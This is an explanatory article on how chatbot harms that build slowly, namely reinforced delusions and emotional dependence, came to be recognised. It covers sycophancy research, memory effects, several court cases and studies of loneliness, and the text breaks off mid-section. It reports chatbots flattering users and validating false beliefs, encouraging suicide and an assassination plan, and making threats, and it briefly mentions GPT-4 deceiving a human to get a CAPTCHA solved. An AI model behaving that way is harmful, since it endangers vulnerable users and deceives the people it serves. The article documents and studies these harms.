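# How slow-building chatbot harms were discovered, from reinforced delusions to companion dependence

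## What slow-building chatbot harms are and how their discovery can be dated

Some chatbot harms build up slowly. A user who half suspects that the neighbours are watching the house may talk to the same chatbot every night for a month and become a little more certain after each conversation. Another may come to prefer the chatbot's company and stop answering friends. Such harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread across many private conversations in which no single reply looks like a failure. Outsiders see little of it while it happens, so they tend to recognise it late. The detection lag is the time between the first cases and their recognition as a pattern, and its length depends on which events one uses to mark the start and end.

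### How a chatbot produces its replies

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to predict how a passage is likely to continue. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's replies can therefore look coherent, empathic or authoritative without being based on comprehension or verified fact. The model keeps no record of the user between replies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells software developers that each request is independent and stateless, so the software must resend the earlier messages with each new one. The programmer Simon Willison explains that the model's input is everything both sides have written so far, plus the latest message.

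A chatbot's earlier replies become part of the text that it continues. If it praised a user's theory an hour ago, that praise and the user's delighted response are both in the input for its next reply, and more praise is a likely continuation. Long conversations also strain the safeguards that developers train into the model. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of this safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. Its example was a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

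Training can push in the same direction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers first tune the model on examples of good answers, then have it respond to prompts, score the responses with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, while others measure whether users liked the answer, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. After an update on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, OpenAI concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Someone who enjoys hearing that a suspicion is correct may well click thumbs-up, but the click doesn't measure how that person is doing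 a month later.

How strongly people reward agreement is less clear than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of human choices between competing answers. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome. Much of the preference arose where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Where users had made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference depended on who was judging. Visitors voting on a public model-ranking site favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values leaned slightly against it.

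The same team found another route to sycophancy in automated judges, which are models that score answers against written criteria. A rubric for "supportiveness", written by another model, rewarded responses that validate the user's views. A small model trained on such rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on opposite rubrics. The researchers had picked the values most likely to produce the effect, so the gap shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is in commercial products.

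Persistent memory extends all this beyond a single chat by carrying information about the user from one conversation into later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT began on 10 April 2025 to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the notes the user had asked it to save. Paying subscribers received the change first, and free users from 3 June 2025 (Willison, 2025). Memory systems typically extract short snippets from old chats, retrieve the ones that seem relevant, and insert them into the model's input, without changing the model itself.

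In May 2025 OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments point to a broader one:

- Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 6.97 points on average, though the rise ranged from 0.3 points in one model to 21.4 in another.
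- Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that memory profiles went with more agreement in several models, but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout.
- Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated users who voiced a misconception in one chat and then tested the model on the same matter. On moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole earlier chat as input, and in 41.2% when a commercial memory product called Mem0 supplied the notes. On science questions the rise was from 1.1% to 3.5%.

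Bensal and colleagues traced most of the effect to extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell to 6.9%. This offers little reassurance about delusions, because people with delusions typically don't accept corrections. All three experiments used test questions or simulated users, so they measure how sensitive models are to memory, not how often real users are harmed.

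### Psychosis, emotional reliance and a disputed label

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis lists the four symptoms clinicians use to identify it: delusions, hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there), disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. A delusion is a firmly held false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Girgis places unusual ideas on a spectrum of conviction from 1 to 100%, and calls an idea a delusion only at 100%, when no doubt remains. In his account, a chatbot typically reinforces an idea the person already had, raising conviction from 20% to 30%, for example, or in the worst case from 99% to 100%. He considers full conviction manageable with medication but not reversible. If he is right, discovering the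 harm is most useful in the months before conviction is complete, when the signs are hardest to see.

"AI psychosis" is a media and research label for psychosis linked to chatbot use. No diagnostic manual recognises it, and psychiatrists object to it partly because the reported cases consist mainly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered thought. In Wired's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* (2025), James MacCabe of King's College London called "psychosis" a misnomer and proposed "AI delusional disorder" instead.

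The other objection is that the label covers different situations. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous separates four roles a chatbot can play. It may be the catalyst of symptoms in someone with no history of them, the amplifier of an existing illness, the co-author of a story that leads the user towards risky acts, or merely the object of a delusion, as when a patient believes the program has supernatural powers. Torous considers the catalyst role very rare and complains that people now apply the label to any case involving AI. Counting only catalyst cases therefore gives a later date for the first case than counting all four.

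Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being, a definition close to the one in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A lonely person who enjoys talking to a chatbot and is otherwise no worse off does not meet this definition. A companion chatbot is one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. By this definition, a general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes a companion when someone treats it as one, whatever its maker intended. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines companion chatbots by whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, while New York's statute also refers to the retention of user history, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

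### One bad reply and many acceptable ones

If a chatbot gives a user working instructions for a poison, anyone who obtains the reply can show it to a chemist and send it to the developer, who can reproduce the failure and assign a team to fix it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, contrast this with a hypothetical user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who saw only one reply would find nothing to object to. But over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and the user finds it harder to consider alternatives.

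Finding the pattern does not establish its cause either. Li and colleagues observe that if a user grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. These harms are also harder to measure, because a tester must decide which change in a person counts as harm, over what period and against what baseline. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, cite a precedent from social media, in which a recommendation system showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide, an outcome that no single recommendation accounts for.

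Some dangers fall between these extremes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) described requests that look ordinary alone but alarming beside signs of distress in an earlier chat. The company had begun to give the model short, temporary notes about such signs, for cases of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In these cases, one message can reveal the danger once the context is known. A delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot push each other towards an increasingly false belief, may contain no such message, or it may contain dozens of replies that a psychiatrist would reject at sight. The distinction therefore concerns how a failure can be found, and some cases don't fit a single category.

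On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone reading messages at random would have to go through about 10,000 to find one with such signs.

### Six dates and the lags between them

The discovery of a diffuse harm has several stages, and six dates mark them.

| Date | Event that fixes it |
|---|---|
| First known harm | The earliest injury that later evidence links to chatbot use, dated to when it happened |
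| First public warning | Someone publishes the concern that such harm could occur |
| First public naming of a pattern | Someone publicly describes several cases as instances of one phenomenon |
| First acknowledgement by a developer | A company admits that its product caused the harm or mishandled signs of it |
| First count | Someone publishes an estimate of how many users or conversations are involved |
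| First safeguard aimed at the harm | A developer changes a product with this harm as a stated reason |

These events may happen out of order. A warning can precede any publicly known case, as a Danish psychiatrist's warning did in 2023, and a safeguard can precede a count of cases. Delusions and dependence also have separate histories, so each needs its own dates.

The case of ChatGPT and delusions shows how much the choice of dates matters. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in some instances missed "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Reminders to take a break during long sessions began the same day, and the first count followed on 27 October. The lag from acknowledgement is therefore zero days to the safeguard and 84 days to the count. But OpenAI presented the reminders as a way to keep users in control of their time, so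 a stricter reader would date the safeguard to the model update that OpenAI described on 27 October, which trained ChatGPT to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. The lag to the safeguard would then also be 84 days.

The date of OpenAI's acknowledgement is open to argument. On 2 May 2025, 94 days before its August statement, OpenAI had already written that sycophantic behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. August is the better date because that statement concerned failures with actual users, whereas the May statement concerned a risk.

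The time from the first known harm to the naming of the pattern measures how long the harm went unrecognised in public. The time from naming to a company's acknowledgement bears on how the company responded, and the time from acknowledgement to a count bears on how soon it published what it could measure. A lag that starts with one company's product and ends with another's statement describes the whole field and cannot show that either company was slow.

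The date of the first known harm is the most likely of the six to change, because people always assign it in retrospect. In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Court records later showed that a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin, and Torous now cites the case as an example of the co-author role. At the time, the public knew about the intruder but had no reason to connect him to a chatbot. Counting from 2021, OpenAI's acknowledgement came at least three years and seven months later, although the Windsor chatbot was another company's product.

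A newly opened court file, chat log or medical record can reveal an older case, which moves the date of the first known harm earlier and lengthens every lag measured from it. The date can also move later if doctors establish that the chatbot played no part in a patient's delusions. Gradual harm has no clear day of onset, so the usable date is that of the first recorded event, such as an arrest, a hospital admission or a death, which comes after the harm has begun. A lag measured from 2021 overstates the delay that anyone could have avoided, because nobody could have recognised a wider pattern from the Windsor intruder's case alone.

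## Early warnings and isolated cases, 2020 to 2024

Staff at OpenAI were arguing about dependence on chatbots in 2020, about two years before the company released ChatGPT. OpenAI already let outside developers build on its large language model, including the maker of Replika, an app in which users create an artificial friend. Many users fell in love with theirs, according to Artem Rodichev, Replika's head of AI at the time, and sexual exchanges were common. When use of the app surged during the pandemic, OpenAI's safety and policy researchers took a closer look. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

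Signs of dependence emerged when Replika began to charge for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, later recalled that distraught users wrote on social media forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. The attachment presumably existed before the charge, but the threat of losing the companion made it visible. The same thing happened when Replika removed features in 2023.

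Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that people in fragile mental health were trusting a model that nobody had trained to provide therapy. When she asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Her test revealed individual bad replies, but it could not measure whether months of using a companion chatbot left a user worse off.

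The staff debate, in memos and Slack messages, included companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report which one ended the arrangement or why. In 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". Sexual material is fairly easy to define and prohibit, but an app that followed the new rule could still foster dependence.

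Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account supports this for dependence and for dangerous advice to vulnerable people, but she does not mention delusions. She was also recalling events from five years earlier, when OpenAI was already facing wrongful-death lawsuits. The debate stayed inside the company, so it was not a public warning.

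The subject came up again at OpenAI in 2023, after Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the Bing chatbot made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI employees then discussed how "misaligned" models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, might manipulate people.

### The intruder at Windsor Castle

On 25 December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest public account of his conversations with a chatbot.

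Chail joined Replika on 2 December 2021, 23 days before his arrest, and created a companion called Sarai. Three days later he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and the chatbot replied that it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it replied that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

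The chatbot encouraged Chail's plan, but some of its other replies helped to end it. On 11 December it had written that his purpose was to live, and Chail later told police that he gave himself up because he remembered those words. The judge accepted that explanation.

Chail conceived the plan early in 2021, before he began using the app. In September he searched online for the royal family's Christmas at Sandringham, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. Three psychiatrists gave evidence over six days. Two considered him psychotic at the time of the offence, including Dr Brown, who treated him. The prosecution's expert, Professor Blackwood, did not, and thought that Chail had always known he was talking to a machine. Despite this disagreement, Blackwood thought the app's supportive programming may have bolstered Chail's intentions, and Brown considered him particularly vulnerable to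 its encouragement.

Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by 25 December, possibly as early as September, and that the idea of killing the Queen was not a product of his illness. He also found that Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. Chail had chosen his target and bought his weapon before he began talking to Sarai, so the chatbot cannot have given him the plan, and Torous's description of it as a co-author fits awkwardly. It is unclear whether the chatbot deepened the psychosis, because the illness may have begun before or after he joined the app.

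The public learned of the chat logs from a hearing at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in July 2023. On 5 October 2023 Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a high-security psychiatric hospital.

### A death in Belgium

A second case had reached the newspapers before that hearing. On 28 March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* on a man in his thirties with two young children who had become severely anxious about climate change. He began to confide in Eliza, a character on an app called Chai, and died by suicide six weeks later. His widow, who spoke anonymously, was convinced that he would still be alive without those conversations.

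According to The Markup (2023), which drew on the widow's testimony and chat logs seen by La Libre, the man talked to Eliza more and more as the weeks passed. He came to believe that Eliza and artificial intelligence could solve the climate crisis. Towards the end, he proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him, telling him they would live together in paradise.

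The logs therefore show both a belief that grew over weeks and a few replies that anyone would call dangerous. The newspaper De Standaard tried the same chatbot technology and found that it could encourage suicide, but a short test could not reproduce the growth of the belief. No clinician had publicly assessed whether the belief was a delusion, and the man's distress had begun about two years before his death, long before he started using Eliza.

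The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) named OpenAI's chatbot in its headline, but the article correctly identified the model as GPT-J, an open-source system from the research group EleutherAI. Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, called the death "a serious precedent" and spoke of the dangers of ChatGPT. He set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, and asked for a clear definition of who is responsible in such cases.

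### A psychiatrist's hypothesis

In August 2023, between the Old Bailey hearing and Chail's sentence, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed in a Schizophrenia Bulletin editorial that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the conversation is so realistic that users easily get the impression of a real person at the other end, while knowing that there is none. According to PsyPost's summary, he thought this "cognitive dissonance" could fuel delusions in people predisposed to them. He also saw a risk in the technology's obscure inner workings, which leave plenty of room for speculation and paranoia.

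The 2023 editorial was a clinician's conjecture. He had no confirmed cases, and readers at the time had no strong reason to treat the editorial as more than that. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had experimented with ChatGPT and similar programs, and his "gut feeling" was that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. The title of his follow-up editorial, accepted on 26 July 2025, describes the change in the evidence since 2023 as a move from guesswork to emerging cases.

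It was nonetheless the first public warning about delusions in this history, published about 20 months after Chail's arrest. Newspapers had already reported two cases that might have illustrated it. About two months later, Hilliard, the English judge who sentenced Chail, found that Chail had held a delusional belief about his chatbot companion. Because Hilliard was deciding a sentence, he had no reason to consider whether other users were at risk.

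After the editorial appeared, chatbot users, and especially their relatives, wrote privately to Østergaard, a psychiatrist, about experiences that seemed to support his hypothesis. In 2025 he was still calling for clinicians to publish case reports, since most of what the public knew came from the press.

### Sewell Setzer and the Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters, in April 2023. *Incident 826*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, reconstructs what followed. His mother, Megan Garcia, tried to limit his use between late 2023 and early 2024. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14, after exchanging messages with a chatbot modelled on a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*.

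Several months passed before a lawyer heard of the case. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) describes the phone call that brought it to Meetali Jain. Hundreds of people have since contacted Jain about suicides, delusions and dependency that they blame on chatbots. On 22 October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son's mental health declined quickly and severely after he began using the app, and that the chatbot drew him into a sexual and emotionally manipulative relationship and urged him to "come home" to it shortly before his death. She also alleged that the company lacked safeguards against dangerous dependence.

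Character.AI responded to the suit by announcing what it called "stringent" safety features, including better detection of harmful conversations. It had already raised the app's age rating from 12 to 17 in July 2024. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment free speech grounds. The judge refused, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

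Garcia's case never reached trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. The parties had agreed to settle, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The same defendants settled several other families' suits.

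### Why nobody joined the cases

The chatbot's role became public only after the harm in each case, and the delay varied.

| Case | First use of the app | Recorded event | Chatbot's role made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail, Replika, United Kingdom | 2 December 2021 | Arrest, 25 December 2021 | By 5 July 2023 | 557 days |
| Belgian man, Chai, Belgium | Six weeks before his death | Death, exact date unclear | 28 March 2023 | Unclear |
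| Setzer, Character.AI, United States | April 2023 | Death, 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 237 days |

The apps belonged to different companies, so no developer could have found more than one of these cases in its own records. The press also covered them as different kinds of stories, each built around its strangest detail. Chail's was reported as a crime, and the Associated Press article *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023) opened with his Star Wars obsession and chatbot "girlfriend". Coverage of the Belgian case focused on climate anxiety and then regulation. Headlines about Setzer focused on a boy who had fallen in love with a Game of Thrones character. A reader who followed all three stories would have needed some reason to look past these details and compare the chatbot conversations.

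The AI Incident Database had recorded harms from AI since 2020. Such a register is meant to help people compare cases, but it gave Chail, the Belgian man and Setzer separate entries, and its editors did little to connect them. The Belgian man's page, *Incident 505*, lists only one similar case, in which GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Chail's page, *Incident 569*, lists no similar cases.

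The database's rules help to explain this. Its editors can group a new case under an earlier one as a "variant", but only if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced the category because each entry takes editors time, and the rule suits a defective product that fails repeatedly in the same way. These cases could not qualify because they involved different systems (Replika, Chai and Character.AI) and different harms (attempted assassination and suicide).

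The rule was only part of the obstacle, because editors can also cover many people in one entry. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106*, dated 13 June 2025, includes users of both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. An automated classifier has placed the entries for Chail, the Belgian man and Setzer in one category, "overreliance and unsafe use". That category is too broad to direct anyone to cases about delusions or companions, but someone who had filtered by it and read the results would have found all three cases together.

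The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another register, which collects news reports automatically. It also filed the cases separately, and its machine-written explanations are unreliable about cause. In the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), the summary correctly names GPT-J, but the explanation describes a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) treats the chatbot as a direct contributor to Setzer's death, when this was still an allegation in a suit his mother had filed about two weeks earlier.

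Editors had good reason to hesitate before naming a chatbot as the cause. Chail made his plan before he started using the app, the Belgian man had been anxious for two years, and the evidence about Setzer came mainly from one side of a lawsuit. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that such uncertainty is unavoidable in incident reporting and that some patterns of harm are structurally hard to index. Both registers also relied on published reports, so they missed unreported cases, such as a marriage that ended over a chatbot or a week spent in a psychiatric ward.

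### Whether the evidence in 2024 was enough

A fair assessment of these early warnings uses only what a diligent outsider could have known at the end of 2024, because a pattern is easy to see once someone has named it.

An outsider comparing these cases could have seen the resemblance. Chail's companion agreed that they would be united in death, the Belgian man's chatbot promised a shared life in paradise, and Setzer's allegedly asked him to come home to it. All three had treated a chatbot as a confidant or lover, and it had responded to talk of death by offering a way to be together. The outsider could also have known of a plausible mechanism, since a researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. Østergaard's hypothesis was available too. In December 2024 another family sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had suggested violence and self-harm to a 17-year-old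 in Texas.

That was enough to infer that companion apps could be dangerous to suicidal or isolated users, and some people did. By the end of the year, The Washington Post had published an article headlined "AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide." The American Psychological Association later cited the Florida and Texas cases together in a warning to federal regulators. Those two cases were easier to connect because they involved the same app and company.

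The evidence for a pattern of delusions was much weaker. Only Chail had a psychiatric assessment on the public record, and two of the psychiatrists who assessed him believed he was ill before he joined Replika. The Belgian man's belief about Eliza may have been a delusion or a desperate hope. None of the cases involved ChatGPT, where most of the delusions that became public in 2025 occurred, so a reader in 2024 could reasonably have thought the danger lay in romantic role-play and not in general assistants. The sample was also skewed, because these cases reached the press for ending in a death or an attack on the Queen. The apps had millions of users, some of whom would have become psychotic or suicidal even without a chatbot. Even the offers of union after death may have come partly from the users, since chatbots continue the stories that people bring to them.

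In 2024 the evidence did not establish that chatbots reinforce delusions, but it justified looking for more cases, by asking psychiatric patients about chatbot use or by searching conversations for signs of delusion. Krueger's tests had shown that a general-purpose model could give dangerous answers to vulnerable people without any role-play. Her results would have strengthened the argument for a search, but outsiders did not have them. The Times published her account in November 2025, about five years after she ran the tests.

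## Studies of emotional use, loneliness and dependence since 2024

The cases known to the public by the end of 2024 did not show whether ordinary users were growing lonelier or more dependent. Answering that question required measuring many users, most of them healthy, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did in two linked studies that began in autumn 2024. They announced the results on 21 March 2025 in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, more than four years after OpenAI's staff had argued about Replika.

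### What OpenAI measured on its own platform

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study, which OpenAI ran alone. The company compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking aloud with ChatGPT. "Power users" had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of everyone who used it. In mid-November 2024 a pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 questions, and 4,076 people did, 1,743 of them power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did, and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Users of withdrawn models later expressed the same kind of distress in public. Because people chose whether to respond, the survey cannot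 show how common these reactions are among all users.

OpenAI also used classifiers, programs that label text automatically, to examine conversations. Each of the 25 classifiers used a language model to check one thing, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five covered broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The company ran about 36 million checks on more than 3 million conversations. No employee read the conversations, and OpenAI kept only the labels.

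Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional cues. The top tenth triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI then fitted a trend line to each user's labels over time. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed emotional cues in a growing share of their conversations.

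If a slow-building harm appeared anywhere, it would be in that last group. But OpenAI could not tell whether the chatbot or some event in the person's life had caused the rise, because it knew little about these users and had chosen not to read what they said. None of the five themes concerned false beliefs. Østergaard had published his hypothesis about delusions 15 months before the survey, but a classifier for loneliness or dependence would not have identified a delusion.

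### The month-long trial

For the second study, the two institutions recruited 2,539 American adults and paid $100 to each person who finished. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report on the 981 who did. Participants received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive voice meant to be engaging) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people chose their own topics, some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. This made nine conditions with about 109 people in each.

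Four questionnaires measured the outcomes: loneliness, contact with family and friends, dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which is compulsive use that damages other parts of life. The dependence questionnaire covered craving, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Emotional reliance is broader than what any one of these scales measures.

The table gives the main results in scale points. The daily use column shows the difference associated with additional time of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely usage varied among participants.

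| Outcome and scale | Average at first measurement | One standard deviation more daily use | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | 3.23 | −0.05 | +0.03, not significant | No clear difference |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 1.45 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
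| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 1.20 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The effects are small, and dependence started near the bottom of its scale. Even so, by the end of the trial, the tenths of the sample with the longest usage were socialising less and scoring higher on dependence and problematic use than lighter users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day. Even the most active participant averaged under 28, and the researchers watched for extreme use but found none. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT, so the trial covered only the mild end of the behaviour that worried its designers.

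The result for voice surprised OpenAI, which had expected speech to draw people into emotional use more than text would. When time spent was held constant, people who talked to the chatbot ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded among those who talked longest. But people with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, so an analysis that holds time constant leaves out any harm the voice did by prolonging conversations.

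### Why heavy use may not be the cause

The study randomly assigned which chatbot each participant used and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum. Some may have chatted more because they were already drifting away from friends, so the extra chatting may not have caused the drift.

The trial contains some evidence of this. People who socialised less at the start used the chatbot slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Usage had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for less than 5% of the differences between people in that change. The link between long use and worse outcomes remained after Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score. This adjustment accounts for loneliness that existed on the first day, but not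 for events during the trial, such as a break-up in the second week that leaves someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the study had no comparison group. Average loneliness fell by 0.02 points over the month, but the researchers could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the holidays or the season.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to randomising use itself. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by an estimated 0.10 relative to the shorter one. If the breaks had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Two weeks after people resumed using AI, the estimated gap was 0.16. The 14-day group also met more people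 in person and spent more time socialising, and some wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

This experiment gives better evidence of cause than the 2025 trial, but it concerns a different way that AI use could lead to loneliness. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, so they lost contact mainly because they no longer needed to ask a colleague or friend. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable. The experiment does not show that emotional conversations make people dependent.

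### Warmer chatbots and growing attachment

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomly varied how friendly a chatbot was. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal activity of Meta's model Llama 3.1 to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour, making five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. They randomly assigned each person in a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional topics or British policy. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second trial gave another 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later.

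People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with warm versions, and it rose over the month. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, a little above the level of a typical model released in 2025.

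After a month, people who used warm and cold versions of the chatbot had the same emotional health, with no reliable difference in loneliness and social connection. Those who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect they missed a benefit rather than being harmed.

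They also sorted participants by how their wanting and liking changed. In 23% of people, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which the team treats as a sign that dependency is forming. Compared with cold versions, warm versions produced one additional such person for every 23 people exposed, or one for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics. These people had no diagnosis, and their sadness rose mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so ordinary regret may account for part of the 23%. Regret explains the gap between warm and cold versions less easily, because everyone faced the same ending.

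### Relief after a chat, loneliness after a year

Studies of companion chatbots can seem to contradict each other because some measure effects within an hour of a conversation and others over the following months. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people rated their loneliness before and after daily chats with an AI companion. Ratings averaged 36.6 before a chat and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Loneliness also fell gradually in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins made participants feel cared for.

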